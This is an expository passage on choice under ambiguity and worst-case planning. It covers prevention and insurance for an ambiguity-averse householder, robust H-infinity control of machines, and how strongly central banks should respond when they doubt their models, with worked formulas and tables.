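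When the householder also faces other risks, the threshold is the level of sure wealth that Alary and colleagues call the precautionary equivalent. At that level, an extra dollar matters as much as it does on average in the outcomes without the ambiguous loss. Suppose a householder with logarithmic utility who avoids the ambiguous loss will end up with 100 or 300 dollars, at even odds. The precautionary equivalent is 150 dollars, while the sure amount the householder would find as good as this gamble is about 173. If the ambiguous loss would leave less than 150, ambiguity aversion lowers spending on a flat cut. If it would leave between 150 and 173, ambiguity aversion raises that spending, because the householder would miss the money less after the ambiguous loss than on average in the other outcomes.

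The negative result is stronger when effort spreads the candidate probabilities further apart. For example, a lock might lower the probability of burglary from 0.1 to 0.02 in a quiet street but only from 0.3 to 0.28 in a dangerous one. The best guess is a fall from 0.2 to 0.15. In the 100-dollar example, where each dollar counts equally, the best-guess householder would pay up to 5 dollars for this lock and the maxmin householder up to 2 dollars.

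For a maxmin householder who dislikes risk, a short calculation gives the dividing line. Let $a(e)$ be the distance from the best-guess probability up to the worst one after spending $e$. Compared with the best guess, the worst case costs an additional $a(e)$ times the utility lost in a burglary. More effort reduces this additional cost, and worst-case concern therefore favours more prevention, when

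$$-\frac{a'(e)}{a(e)}>\frac{u'(w-e-L)-u'(w-e)}{u(w-e)-u(w-e-L)}.$$

The left side is the rate at which effort shrinks the ambiguity. The right side measures risk aversion and is zero for someone who values each dollar equally. For the logarithmic householder, the right side is about 0.007, so the first dollar spent on prevention must close at least 0.7 per cent of the gap. A flat cut closes none of the gap, so it fails the test, but the proportional cut in the table passes easily. Peter and Toquebeuf (2025), in *Mean-preserving capacities*, study a close relative of maxmin in which the model set extends equally far on either side of the best guess. Their condition, as Peter describes it, also compares the person's risk aversion with the rate at which ambiguity decays.

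### Doubt about whether prevention works

The results for insurance, flat cuts and proportional cuts have the same signs in the smooth model and in maxmin. The maxmin householder would pay nothing for the untested device, but a householder in the smooth model can be willing to pay for it. Suppose the probability of loss is 0.1 or 0.3 and the device either halves it or does nothing, which gives four models with equal weight. Take a householder who values each dollar equally, with $\phi(U)=-e^{-\alpha U}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means more aversion to ambiguity. At $\alpha=0$ this householder would pay 5 dollars for the device. At $\alpha=0.05$, which makes the higher probability count almost three times as much as the lower one before any purchase, the householder would still pay 5.04 dollars. The amount falls to 3.20 dollars at $\alpha=0.2$ and 1.39 dollars at $\alpha=0.5$.

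A moderately averse householder worries that the device may fail, but also gives more weight to the dangerous case in which a working device would be most useful, and these two effects roughly cancel out. The maxmin householder gives no weight to the chance that the device works, so the amount this householder would pay depends entirely on the least the device could do. If tests showed that it always removes at least a tenth of the probability of loss, the maxmin householder would pay up to 3 dollars. Evidence that it often works very well would not change that amount.

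### Paying before the danger arrives

Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, objects to the timing in the earlier models, where people pay for prevention and suffer the loss in the same period. His example is a young person who takes up sport to lower the risk of a heart attack decades later. The effort costs something now, when nothing is in doubt, and the benefit comes later. The person maximizes

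$$u(w_1-e)+\phi^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\phi(U(e,\theta))\big]\Big),$$

where $w_1$ is wealth today and $U(e,\theta)$ is now expected utility in the second period. Ambiguity enters only the second term, so it can no longer make the effort feel more expensive.

A flat cut in the probability of loss now raises later expected utility by the same amount under every model, including the worst. As Berger points out, a maxmin agent therefore chooses exactly as much prevention as a best-guess agent, and the small fall in the middle row of the logarithmic table disappears. An agent whose aversion to ambiguity weakens as expected utility rises chooses more prevention than the best-guess agent, because the higher expected utility also makes the remaining ambiguity easier to bear. Berger calls a condition of this kind ambiguity prudence. If prevention also brings the candidate probabilities closer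 together, an agent with constant aversion to ambiguity chooses more of it too.

The remaining case is effort that spreads the possible probabilities of loss further apart. Berger's condition then no longer guarantees more prevention. He considers this case implausible, and he is probably right about exercise or ordinary locks. But a new device with no record, or a measure that works only where the danger is already small, could plausibly have this effect.

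Berger's model also leaves out saving. In a similar model with known odds, Peter found that letting people save restores the results of the one-period model, since saving and prevention both draw on the same early income. His survey cites his work with Heinzel, in which saving and self-insurance crowd out self-protection under reasonable assumptions.

### An insurer in town

Insurance is the most obvious alternative to prevention. In the example of the 100-dollar loss and the alarm that halves its probability, if an insurer offers full cover for 22 dollars, its own estimate of the expected loss plus a tenth, the best-guess householder, who expects to lose 20, declines and would still pay up to 10 for the alarm. The maxmin householder buys the policy. With the alarm and no policy, this householder's worst-case expected loss would be 15 dollars, which is 7 less than the premium, so they would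 now pay at most 7 for the alarm, compared with 15 before insurance was available. The maxmin householder now values the alarm less than the best-guess householder does, the same reversal that occurred with the two millers when a good enough job was available in town.

If the insurer rewards prevention, the order reverses again. With the alarm in place, the expected loss is 10 dollars and the premium falls to 11, so the alarm saves the maxmin householder 11 dollars for certain. According to Courbage and colleagues, Ehrlich and Becker had already found, for known odds, that insurance discourages self-protection by narrowing the difference between good and bad outcomes, but encourages it if the premium falls when the customer takes care. Self-protection and market insurance can therefore be complements, whereas self-insurance and market insurance are substitutes when both work reliably.

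The discount can make even the untested device worth buying. An insurer that trusts the best guess of a 25 per cent cut would lower the premium to 16.50, and the maxmin householder would then pay up to 5.50 for the device. Without the policy it was worth nothing to the householder, but now the insurer bears the uncertainty about whether it works.

All this requires an insurer that plans for a lower probability of loss than its customer does. *Ambiguity and loss aversion* (Nakamoto, Mori and Okuyama, 2020) cites earlier studies in which insurers ask for higher premiums when the odds are ambiguous. An insurer that also planned for a probability of 0.3 and kept the same margin would charge 33 dollars, more than even the maxmin householder will pay. That householder would go back to offering 15 dollars for the alarm.

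Alary and colleagues also examine which policy is best for an ambiguity-averse householder. When only the probability of a loss is ambiguous and the odds of its size are known, the best policy has a plain deductible, and ambiguity aversion makes the deductible smaller. In their example of ambiguity about the large loss, a person with a wealth of 3 may lose nothing, 1 or 2. The large loss is impossible under the good model and happens half the time under the bad one. The best policy hedges against the bad model as well as the loss. It pays 0.407 after the small loss and 1.630 after the large one, so the person ends up richer after losing 2 than after losing 1.

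In their model, ambiguity aversion always raises the price a person will pay to remove a risk completely. But they infer from earlier work by Gollier that it can fail to raise demand for partial cover when the ambiguity takes more complicated forms.

### Prevention in the laboratory

Experiments have found smaller effects than the theory might suggest. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity on the Valuation*, built two experimental markets for self-insurance and self-protection. Peter summarizes the result as weak evidence that ambiguity about the probability of loss affects what people will pay. *Impact Of Outcome Ambiguity On Self-Insurance And Self-Protection* studied ambiguity about the size of the loss and again found only a weak effect. People were averse to this ambiguity when the loss was small and indifferent to it when the loss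 was large. When the risks were known, they did not treat self-insurance and self-protection differently.

Nakamoto and colleagues studied full insurance, where the prediction is firmest. They had 278 students in Japan earn 1,000 points by adding up numbers and then state the most they would pay for cover at seven probabilities of loss, which ran from 2 to 20 per cent when the odds were known. Some students knew the odds, and others faced slight or considerable ambiguity. The answers fitted existing theories when the odds were known or considerably ambiguous. Under slight ambiguity, they did not fit ambiguity aversion, prospect theory (in which losses weigh more than gains) or a combination of the two. That counts against the simple view that demand for insurance rises whenever the set of models widens.

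*The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (Bajtelsmit, Coats and Thistle, 2015) provides the clearest result on prevention. When insurance was not available, subjects invested more in precaution if they knew the probability of loss than if it was ambiguous. Bajtelsmit and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may explain why people tend to overinsure against liability instead of taking the care that the law expects of them. The result matches the direction that Alary and colleagues derive for flat cuts, and it supports the view that worried people seek insurance before they try to control the risk.

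Worst-case reasoning is only one possible cause. Peter cites a lecture in which Han Bleichrodt attributes poor prevention of health risks largely to likelihood insensitivity, the habit of responding too little to changes in probability. Someone with that habit would undervalue a better lock even without imagining the worst.

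## A regulator holding a machine steady against the worst disturbance

The miller and the householder each make one decision and then wait for the outcome. A regulator, such as an autopilot or an engine governor, keeps measuring a machine and correcting it. Its designer chooses a rule for turning measurements into corrections, and robust control began as a way to find rules that still work when the designer's model of the machine is wrong.

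By the 1970s many engineers used linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer writes down a linear model of the machine, assumes random noise of known strength, and minimizes an average cost that penalizes both deviations from the target and the effort of correcting them. A best-guess agent plans the same way. If the regulator can measure the machine's whole state, the resulting rule keeps the machine stable even if it responds only half as strongly as modelled.

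Usually, though, the regulator has to estimate part of the state from noisy measurements. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what safety margin remains in that case. The whole abstract reads "There are none." Doyle's proof is an example of a machine that runs away without correction. If $m$ is its true strength of response relative to the model, the optimal regulator can keep it stable only if

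$$m < 1+\frac{1}{df}, \qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q}, \quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma},$$

where $q$ is the penalty on deviations and $\sigma$ is the assumed strength of the noise. Since $d$ and $f$ are always above 4, a machine that responds one sixteenth more strongly than the model will defeat the regulator whatever the designer's settings. Raising either setting shrinks the margin towards zero.

In *doyle counterexample*, a letter to Doyle, Skogestad calculates that for $q=\sigma=1$ the regulator fails if the true strength is below 0.92 or above 1.06 times the modelled one. With the whole state measured, the lower limit is 0.47 and there is no upper limit. Skogestad also found that the good margins return if the designer changes where the noise enters the model and designs as if the noise were very large. He suspects that bad cases are rare when engineers choose reasonable settings, because LQG methods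 are used almost everywhere. But Doyle had shown that optimality under the best guess guarantees nothing about nearby models, and Williams (2015), in *Model Uncertainty and Robust Control in Monetary Policy*, lists Doyle's result as an influential example in the turn towards robust control.

### Charging the opponent for each push

In 1979, the engineer George Zames proposed instead to minimize the peak of the machine's sensitivity over all frequencies, which means the machine's response to the most harmful steady vibration (Kwakernaak, 1993, *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*). The method became known as H-infinity control, after a space of functions named for the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Kwakernaak describes the designer as seeking protection against "the worst disturbance that nature has in store", so many theorists treat the problem as a game.

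The game takes the same two forms as the game against the imagined opponent in economics. As *hinf optimal control dynamic games* (2018) explains, the designer can limit the total energy of the disturbance, but the standard textbook by Başar and Bernhard first solves a related game in which the opponent is penalized $\gamma^2$ for each unit of energy it uses. Here $\gamma^2$ plays the same role as $\theta$ in Hansen and Sargent's penalty.

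The simplest machine has one number to regulate, its distance $x$ from the target. The controller picks a correction $u$ and the opponent picks a disturbance $w$, so that

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=u+w, \qquad \text{cost}=\int_0^\infty \big(x^2+r\,u^2-\gamma^2 w^2\big)\,dt.$$

The controller acts to lower this cost and the opponent acts to raise it. The number $r$ sets how much effort adds to the cost, so a strong motor that is cheap to run has a low $r$.

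To solve the game, suppose that the cost from any starting point is $p\,x^2$ for some constant $p$. A small change in $x$ then changes the future cost by $2px$ per unit, and the best choices at each moment must satisfy

$$0=\min_u\max_w\big\{x^2+r\,u^2-\gamma^2w^2+2px(u+w)\big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u=-(p/r)x$, and doing the same for $w$ gives $w=(p/\gamma^2)x$. The controller pushes the machine back in proportion to its distance from the target, while the opponent pushes it further away. Putting both choices back into the equation leaves

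$$1=p^2\Big(\frac1r-\frac1{\gamma^2}\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/r-1/\gamma^2}}.$$

The ratio $p/r$ is the gain, which measures how hard the controller pushes for each unit of distance. With $r=1$ and no opponent (infinite $\gamma$), the gain is 1. It rises to 1.155 at $\gamma=2$ and 2.4 at $\gamma=1.1$, and grows without limit as $\gamma$ falls to 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the opponent's penalty for disturbance is too small for any rule to keep the cost finite.

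Larger machines behave the same way. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, derived controller formulas for them and showed that a suitable controller exists only when $\gamma$ is high enough. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, their main controller approaches the LQG one. At any finite $\gamma$, its rule for estimating the state allows for a worst-case disturbance. Even when the whole state is measured, its gain, unlike the LQG gain, depends on where disturbances enter the machine.

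In the scalar game, the constant $p$ gives a guarantee that holds for every disturbance. If the machine starts one unit from its target, the combined cost of deviation and effort never exceeds $p$ plus $\gamma^2$ times the energy of the disturbance that actually arrives. More generally, for any fixed gain $k$ the corresponding figure is

$$C(k)=\gamma^2\left[k-\sqrt{k^2-\frac{1+rk^2}{\gamma^2}}\,\right],$$

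provided that the expression under the root is not negative. Call this the guaranteed cost. At $r=1$ and $\gamma=2$, the best-guess gain of 1 has a guaranteed cost of 1.172, and the worst-case gain of 1.155 lowers it only to 1.155. If no disturbance comes, the harder push costs 1.010 instead of 1. Here the designer pays a premium of 0.010 for 0.017 of protection, so a change in effort alone matters little.

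### A stronger motor or a better enclosure

Equipment makes a larger difference. Suppose the designer can buy either more control, with a motor that lowers $r$ from 1 to 0.5, or shelter, with an enclosure that shuts out the disturbance completely. For a machine that starts one unit from its target, the guaranteed costs are as follows.

| Equipment | Cost with no opponent | Guaranteed cost at $\gamma=2$ |
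|---|---|---|
| As it is | 1.000 | 1.155 |
| Motor that halves the price of effort | 0.707 | 0.756 |
| Full enclosure | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Planning for the worst disturbance instead of none raises the motor's value to the designer from 0.293 to 0.399, and the enclosure's from 0 to 0.155. By the formula from the mill, each increase is the harm the worst case does to the present equipment minus the harm it does to the improved machine. The worst case makes the present equipment worse by 0.155 and the machine with the new motor worse by 0.049, so the motor's value rises by the difference, 0.106. The enclosed machine doesn't get worse at all, so the enclosure's value rises by the full 0.155.

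If the motor and the enclosure have the same price, both designers prefer the motor, but its lead shrinks as the designer's worry grows. The motor is worth 0.293 more than the enclosure without an opponent, 0.244 more at $\gamma=2$ and only 0.077 more at $\gamma=1.1$. The two are also substitutes. The motor is worth 0.293 again to a designer who already has the enclosure, while the enclosure is worth only 0.049 to one who already has the motor.

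The enclosure has no value to the best-guess designer only because that designer expects no disturbance. If the designer expected random shaking of known strength, as LQG control assumes, the enclosure would have value, although the gain would still be 1.

As with the mill, only the effect on the payoff counts, so if the disturbance comes from a neighbour's compressor, switching the compressor off is worth the same 0.155 to the designer. An enclosure that lets half of the disturbance through has the same effect as doubling $\gamma$ from 2 to 4 and is worth 0.122, nearly four fifths of the value of a perfect enclosure.

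### When the machine may respond late

So far the designer has been uncertain only about outside disturbances and has assumed that the machine responds at once. Real motors, valves and sensors have lags, and a model often leaves some of them out. A correction that arrives late, when the machine is already moving back, can push it past the target, and a stronger correction pushes it further.

The small-gain theorem turns this into a limit on effort. Suppose the true response equals the modelled one times $1+\Delta W$. The function $W$ sets the largest relative error at each frequency, and $\Delta$ can be any stable system that never amplifies a signal. Let $T$ measure how strongly the regulated machine follows a command at a given frequency. If the loop is stable under the model, it stays stable under every such error provided that

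$$|W(j\omega)\,T(j\omega)|<1 \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega.$$

A lecture in NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) sketches the proof. If the product of the error's gain and the gain of the rest of the loop is below one at every frequency, a signal that passes once through both comes back smaller, so the error cannot sustain an oscillation. If the product exceeds one at some frequency, the designer can construct a permitted error that returns a signal at that frequency unchanged, so the oscillation never dies out. Engineers can put this most dangerous error into a detailed simulation to see what it does.

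NASA's example has two regulators for the same simple machine. The model of the machine is accurate to about 10 per cent for slow movements and less accurate for faster ones. A gentle regulator, which reacts to changes up to about 6 radians per second, has a largest product of 0.3 and could tolerate errors more than three times the permitted size. A more forceful one, which reacts up to 30 radians per second, has a largest product of 1.4. It is stable under the model and has a comfortable margin by the classical measure, but an error 0.70 times the permitted size makes it oscillate at 199 radians per second.

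For the scalar machine, a gain of $k$ gives $|T|=k/\sqrt{\omega^2+k^2}$. If time is in seconds, a delay of up to $\tau$ seconds causes a relative error of at most $\tau\omega$. The product approaches $\tau k$ at high frequencies without reaching it, so the test comes down to

$$k\le \frac1\tau.$$

If the delay is at most 0.8 seconds, the gain limit is 1.25 and the worst-case gain of 1.155 is safe. If the delay could be as long as 1.5 seconds, the limit falls to 0.667, so the worst-case designer must use a gain at least a third lower than the gain of 1 chosen by the best-guess designer, who trusts the model. Planning for the worst outside disturbance raised the gain from 1 to 1.155, but uncertainty about the machine's own timing lowers it to 0.667 or less.

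This limit is stricter than a pure delay requires, because the test also covers every other error of the same size. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and no other error, the machine is stable up to a gain of 1.047. Kwakernaak warns that bounds of this kind may admit far more errors than can occur. They suit lags and other fast effects that the model leaves out, but can be far too strict when the error is in a single uncertain number. In Kwakernaak's example with a lag, the rough calculation gave a limit of 1 for the time constant, and the exact limit was 1.18.

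Still, the best-guess designer can make the machine unstable. The new motor lowers the penalty on effort, so this designer would raise the gain from 1 to 1.414. A delay of 1.5 seconds would then make the machine unstable, although it would have just remained stable at the old gain. Skogestad's calculations for Doyle's machine show the same pattern. When the whole state is measured, raising the penalty on deviations from 1 to 1,000 makes the regulator push harder and cuts the delay it can tolerate from 0.27 seconds to 0.045.

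A designer who cares only about stability may do best to do nothing. Kwakernaak points out that if a machine is stable by itself, and stays so under every error the designer considers, switching the controller off is the most robust choice. It also leaves every disturbance uncorrected, so designers have to weigh stability against performance. They can't switch off the controller if the machine is unstable by itself, because the controller must react faster than the machine runs away. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, illustrate the conflict by balancing an extensible pointer on the hand. A shorter pointer falls faster, but the person's reaction time stays the same.

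### Pushing harder and buying equipment

An H-infinity calculation determines how hard to push with a given set of equipment. To find what new equipment is worth, the designer has to solve the problem again with each possible purchase. The strength of the push and the value of new equipment can move in opposite directions, as the next table shows for a machine with $r=1$ that starts one unit from its target.

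| | No opponent, lag ignored | $\gamma=2$, no lag | $\gamma=2$, lag up to 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with present equipment | 1.000 | 1.155 | 0.667 |
| Value of halving the price of effort | 0.293 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Value of a full enclosure | 0 | 0.155 | 0.429 |
| Value of a motor known to respond promptly | 0 | 0 | 0.357 |

The last column uses the small-gain limit on effort and, as before, the guaranteed cost against outside disturbance. This treats uncertainty about disturbance and uncertainty about lag separately. A single guarantee covering both would be harder to give.

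In that column, the worst-case designer pushes less hard than the best-guess designer but would still pay more for the motor that makes effort cheaper. Someone who saw only the weaker push might conclude that worry had reduced the designer's interest in control, but the higher price the designer would pay suggests the opposite. The enclosure is also worth more than the motor here. With no doubt about timing, the motor was worth more at every level of worry, but now the designer can't use all the force it offers, while the enclosure works without any push.

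A motor that responds promptly removes the limit on effort, so it raises the value of cheap effort from 0.336 back to 0.399. The designer might not need to buy one. A test showing that the present motor's lag never exceeds 0.86 seconds would be worth 0.357, the same as the new motor, because the safe limit would then be just above the gain of 1.155 that the designer wants to use. Neither would be worth anything to the best-guess designer, who assumes that there is no lag.

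With longer possible lags, a cheaper motor can become useless. At $\gamma=2$, the machine needs a gain of at least 0.577 to have a finite guaranteed cost, and it can't use a gain that high if the lag could exceed 1.73 seconds. The cheaper motor lowers the necessary gain to 0.535, so the guaranteed cost stays finite for lags up to 1.87 seconds. If the lag could be 2 seconds, the cheaper motor alone is worth nothing to the worst-case designer, but the enclosed machine could still run at a gain of 0.5, with a guaranteed cost of 1.25.

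People who steer or balance things face similar trade-offs. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (2010) reports an experiment in which subjects controlled the position of a ball and lost points for both errors and effort. When effort carried a smaller penalty, they corrected more strongly and made smaller errors, as the formula for the gain predicts with or without an opponent.

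Evidence that people plan for the worst disturbance is weaker. In *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, Liu, Cooke and colleagues (2026) had 22 people steer a moving platform along virtual roads while it pushed them about at random. Drivers who went from a narrow road to a wide one kept steering as they had before, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a preference for robustness. But drivers who went from a wide road to a narrow one also largely kept steering as they had, so habit could explain much of the result.

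A person holding a cup on a bumpy bus can correct for each jolt, or can tense opposing muscles to stiffen the arm so that jolts move it less. According to *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty* (2024), greater uncertainty justifies more stiffening, although correcting generally uses less energy. H-infinity models predict stronger corrections than models based on average outcomes, but they don't predict stiffening. A stiff arm resists a jolt immediately, before any correction could arrive, and models that ignore nerve delays don't account for this advantage.

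## A central bank that doubts its own model: stronger or weaker intervention

A central bank works much like the regulator of a machine. It watches inflation and output, and moves an interest rate to bring them back to target. But it knows its economy far less well than an engineer knows an engine. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether a bank that distrusts its model should react more or less strongly to bad news. A strong reaction is an attempt to take control. Leaving the interest rate alone avoids one particular unknown, the effect of changing it.

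### Brainard's reason to do less

The best-known argument for a weaker reaction comes from a 1967 paper by the economist William Brainard. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009), restates it for a bank with a single target. Let $y$ be the distance of inflation from its target, $x$ a shock that the bank can see, and $r$ the amount by which it raises the interest rate. Then

$$y = x-(k+\varepsilon)\,r+v.$$

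Here $k$ is the bank's estimate of how much a higher rate lowers inflation, $\varepsilon$ is the error in that estimate, and $v$ stands for everything else that the bank can't foresee. The two errors are independent and average zero, with variances $\sigma_k^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$. If the bank's loss is $y^2$, its expected loss and its best response are

$$(x-kr)^2+r^2\sigma_k^2+\sigma_v^2, \qquad r=\frac{x}{k+\sigma_k^2/k}.$$

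A bank that was sure of $k$ would set $r=x/k$ and expect to cancel the whole shock. Doubt about $k$ makes the denominator larger, so the bank moves the rate less. With $k=1$ and $\sigma_k=0.5$, it aims to cancel 80 per cent of the shock. A larger move magnifies the bank's error about the rate's effect and so makes inflation more volatile, which is the middle term of the expected loss. Doubt about $v$ doesn't affect its choice, because the last term is the same whatever the bank does.

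Brainard's bank knows the probabilities and minimizes its average loss, so it is a best-guess agent whose single model includes a policy instrument with a random effect. Brainard said that only some kinds of doubt call for a weaker response, though later writers sometimes cited the result as a general rule. The result also offered an explanation for why the Federal Reserve seemed to move interest rates much less than was optimal in most models.

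### The first robust rules did more

Around 2000, several economists replaced Brainard's known probabilities with worst-case planning. Most found that the bank should react more strongly than if it trusted its model.

Sargent reached this result in 1999, in a comment on *Policy Rules for Open Economies* by Ball. In Ball's model, shocks in one period are unrelated to shocks in the next. Sargent's bank suspects that this is wrong, so it considers shocks with any pattern over time, as long as their total variance stays the same. Sargent calculated the best rule at three levels of worry. With no worry, the bank raises the interest rate by 1.04 for each unit of output and by 0.82 for each unit of the rule's other indicator, a monetary conditions index. At the highest level of worry, the responses are 1.55 and 2.08. The imagined opponent does the most harm by making shocks persist, so the bank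 treats each shock as larger and longer-lasting than the model implies. The stronger responses lower the economy's peak sensitivity to shocks from 3.13 to 2.22, but if Ball's model is right, they raise the ordinary measure of volatility from 1.57 to 1.97.

*Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) uses two equations that Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson had fitted to postwar American data. In one, inflation depends on its own past and on the output gap, the distance of output from its sustainable level. In the other, the output gap depends on its own past and on the interest rate minus inflation. The bank sets the interest rate by a rule of the kind John Taylor proposed in 1993, with one coefficient for inflation and one for the output gap. Taylor's coefficients were 1.5 and 0.5, but the best ones for this model depend on what the bank doubts.

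| What the bank doubts | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but ordinary random shocks | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Shocks and model together, with a limit on their average size | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Shocks and model together, with a limit on their largest value | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| The model's coefficients, which may change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Only the links between inflation, output and the interest rate | 3.0 | 1.73 |

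Onatski and Stock attribute the strong responses to the bank's worst case, in which the economy is unstable if left alone and the interest rate has almost no effect on it. Only a very forceful rule can help in that case. The responses weaken as the model set becomes more specific. When the errors in the coefficients are linear and don't change over time, the response to inflation falls towards 1, the lowest value that keeps the original model stable.

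*Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (Giannoni 2002) considers a central bank that is unsure how the economy works, while households and firms look ahead and do know. The bank doubts its estimates of two numbers, which govern how far spending responds to interest rates and how quickly prices adjust. Each number can lie up to two standard errors from its estimate, so the first, estimated at 0.157, ranges from 0.092 to 0.223, and the second, estimated at 0.024, ranges from 0.017 to 0.031. The bank also dislikes moving the interest rate, and if it were sure of its model, it would accept some extra inflation to keep the rate steady. Giannoni found that doubt generally makes the bank respond more strongly to both inflation and output, because the robust rule has to work in the economies where shocks do the most damage. His later paper, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with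 Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, adds doubt about the shocks. Stronger responses are again likely, and changes in the rate may also become more persistent.

### Both directions in one model

*Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, by Tetlow and von zur Muehlen of the Federal Reserve Board, found both stronger and weaker responses in a single model of the American economy. It compared a bank that cares mainly about inflation with one that cares mainly about output. When each bank's doubt about its model could take the form of almost any shock, both responded more strongly to inflation. The inflation-minded bank's long-run response rose from 16.7 percentage points on the interest rate for each point of inflation to between 21 and 23, and the output-minded bank's rose from 6.6 to between 8 and 9.

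When the doubt concerned particular coefficients of the model instead, the output-minded bank's response to inflation fell from 6.6 to between 1.1 and 3.2. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen estimated the Federal Reserve's actual long-run responses at 2.6 for inflation and 0.8 for output. A bank that feared a single permanent shift in the persistence of output would choose similar responses of 2.0 and 0.8. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen read their results as a rough hierarchy, in which a bank should act strongly if its doubt is vague and general but with restraint if its doubt is specific.

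That reading needs care, because the bank's aim changed along with its doubts. For specific doubts, it chose the rule that would keep the economy stable under the largest possible errors, regardless of how well the economy would perform. Onatski and Stock did the same in most of their specific cases. As with the machine, aiming only for stability can favour a gentle rule. Some of the gentle rules also perform badly if the model is right. The rule that guards against a one-time shift in every coefficient then produces a loss of 17.3, compared with 3.8 for the rule of a bank without doubts.

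*Modeling Model Uncertainty* (Onatski and Williams, 2003) showed with the Rudebusch–Svensson model that the strong rules can also be fragile. Onatski and Williams calculated a rule that should withstand shocks of almost any pattern and size, with responses of 3.10 to inflation and 1.41 to output. They then added a few more lags to the model, re-estimated it, and looked for versions that fitted the data about as well. The robust rule made the economy unstable in a version statistically very close to the new estimate, inside the 20 per cent confidence region. Taylor's much weaker rule kept the economy stable throughout at least the 60 per cent region.

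In the version of the model where the robust rule fails, a higher interest rate cuts output five times as much in the first quarter as in the original model, and most of the effect then reverses. A bank that moves the rate sharply would keep overshooting. The opponent in the first calculation could choose shocks of any pattern, but the limit on their size did not depend on how much the bank moved the rate. An error about the rate's effect does more damage the more the bank moves it. Much of the strength of the early robust rules therefore came from leaving out uncertainty about the rate's effect, which had worried Brainard.

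Onatski and Williams also traced the strong responses to fears about very slow movements in the economy, such as inflation that creeps up over decades. When they considered only errors that affect business cycles of 6 to 32 quarters, most of the robust rules became weaker. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) reached a similar view in a study of American inflation in the 1970s. They found that robust methods helped only when carefully fitted to the problem, and that the most general version was too strong.

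### When the bank doubts its instrument

Barlevy settles much of the disagreement by giving Brainard's bank a maxmin rule and leaving everything else in the model alone. Take $k=1$ and call the error in the instrument's effect $e$, so that raising the rate by one unit lowers inflation by $1+e$. The bank knows the range of $e$ but not the probabilities within it. Suppose that it responds to a shock $x$ with $r=gx$. It then misses its target by

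$$\big|1-(1+e)\,g\big|$$

times the shock, apart from the noise $v$. The largest miss always occurs at one end of the range. If the rate turns out to be weak, the bank has done too little, and if it turns out to be strong, too much. The bank minimizes the larger of these misses by making them equal, which gives

$$g=\frac{1}{1+\bar e},$$

where $\bar e$ is the midpoint of the range. If $e$ runs from −0.2 to 0.8, the midpoint is 0.3 and the response is 0.77. If $e$ runs from −0.8 to 0.2, the response is 1.43. So the maxmin bank holds back when its main fear is that the rate is too powerful, and pushes harder when its main fear is that the rate is too weak.

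The formula applies only if the bank is sure that a higher rate lowers inflation. If the effect could be positive or negative, the best response is to leave $r$ at zero. Barlevy explains this with the imagined opponent. If the range of effects includes zero, the opponent can choose zero, so the bank can't guarantee any improvement by moving the rate. If the range also includes negative values, the opponent can make any move harmful. But the uncertain effect multiplies $r$, so the opponent's choice makes no difference if the bank does nothing.

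The next table compares the maxmin bank with a Brainard bank that treats every value in the same range as equally likely. A bank that trusted the estimate of 1 would respond with 1 in every row. The last column shows how much of the loss from a shock of size 1 the maxmin bank can be sure of avoiding with the instrument, and therefore how much the instrument is worth to it.

| Effect of the interest rate | Brainard bank's response | Maxmin bank's response | Value of the instrument to the maxmin bank |
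|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.43 | 0.49 |
| −0.1 to 2.1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Barlevy describes the robust policy as a more extreme form of Brainard's restraint. That is true of the last row, but in the other three rows the maxmin bank responds more strongly than the Brainard bank. If the range is centred on the estimate and excludes zero, the maxmin bank does what it would have done if it had no doubts about its model. The Brainard bank gradually does less as doubt increases, while the maxmin bank does not cut back until the sign is in doubt, and then does not act at all.

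The last column shows that doubt about the instrument lowers its value to the bank, whether the doubt strengthens or weakens the response. A bank that trusts its estimate expects to avoid the whole loss, so it values the instrument at 1 in every row. The maxmin bank always values it at less, even in the third row, where it responds 43 per cent more strongly than the trusting bank but values the instrument half as much. This follows from the formula from the mill, because doubt about the instrument lowers the guaranteed value of control but not the value of doing nothing, since an unopposed shock causes a loss of 1 under every model.

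Barlevy also mentions an example by Narayana Kocherlakota and Christopher Phelan in which doing nothing is the maxmin choice even though the government understands its instrument. Intervention can't improve on the best outcome, but it adds a worse possible outcome, as the neighbour's canal did for the miller.

### When the bank doubts how long shocks last

Doubt about the persistence of shocks makes doing nothing dangerous. Barlevy shows this with a simplified version of Sargent's problem. The bank now knows that its instrument has an effect of exactly 1, but it must act before it sees the current shock. It knows only the previous one, and a fraction $\rho$ of that shock carries over:

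$$x_t=\rho\,x_{t-1}+\epsilon_t, \qquad r_t=a\,x_{t-1}, \qquad y_t=(\rho-a)\,x_{t-1}+\epsilon_t.$$

If the bank knew $\rho$, it would set $a=\rho$. Otherwise its mistake adds to the average loss. Measured in units of the variance of the new shock $\epsilon_t$, the addition is

$$\frac{(\rho-a)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

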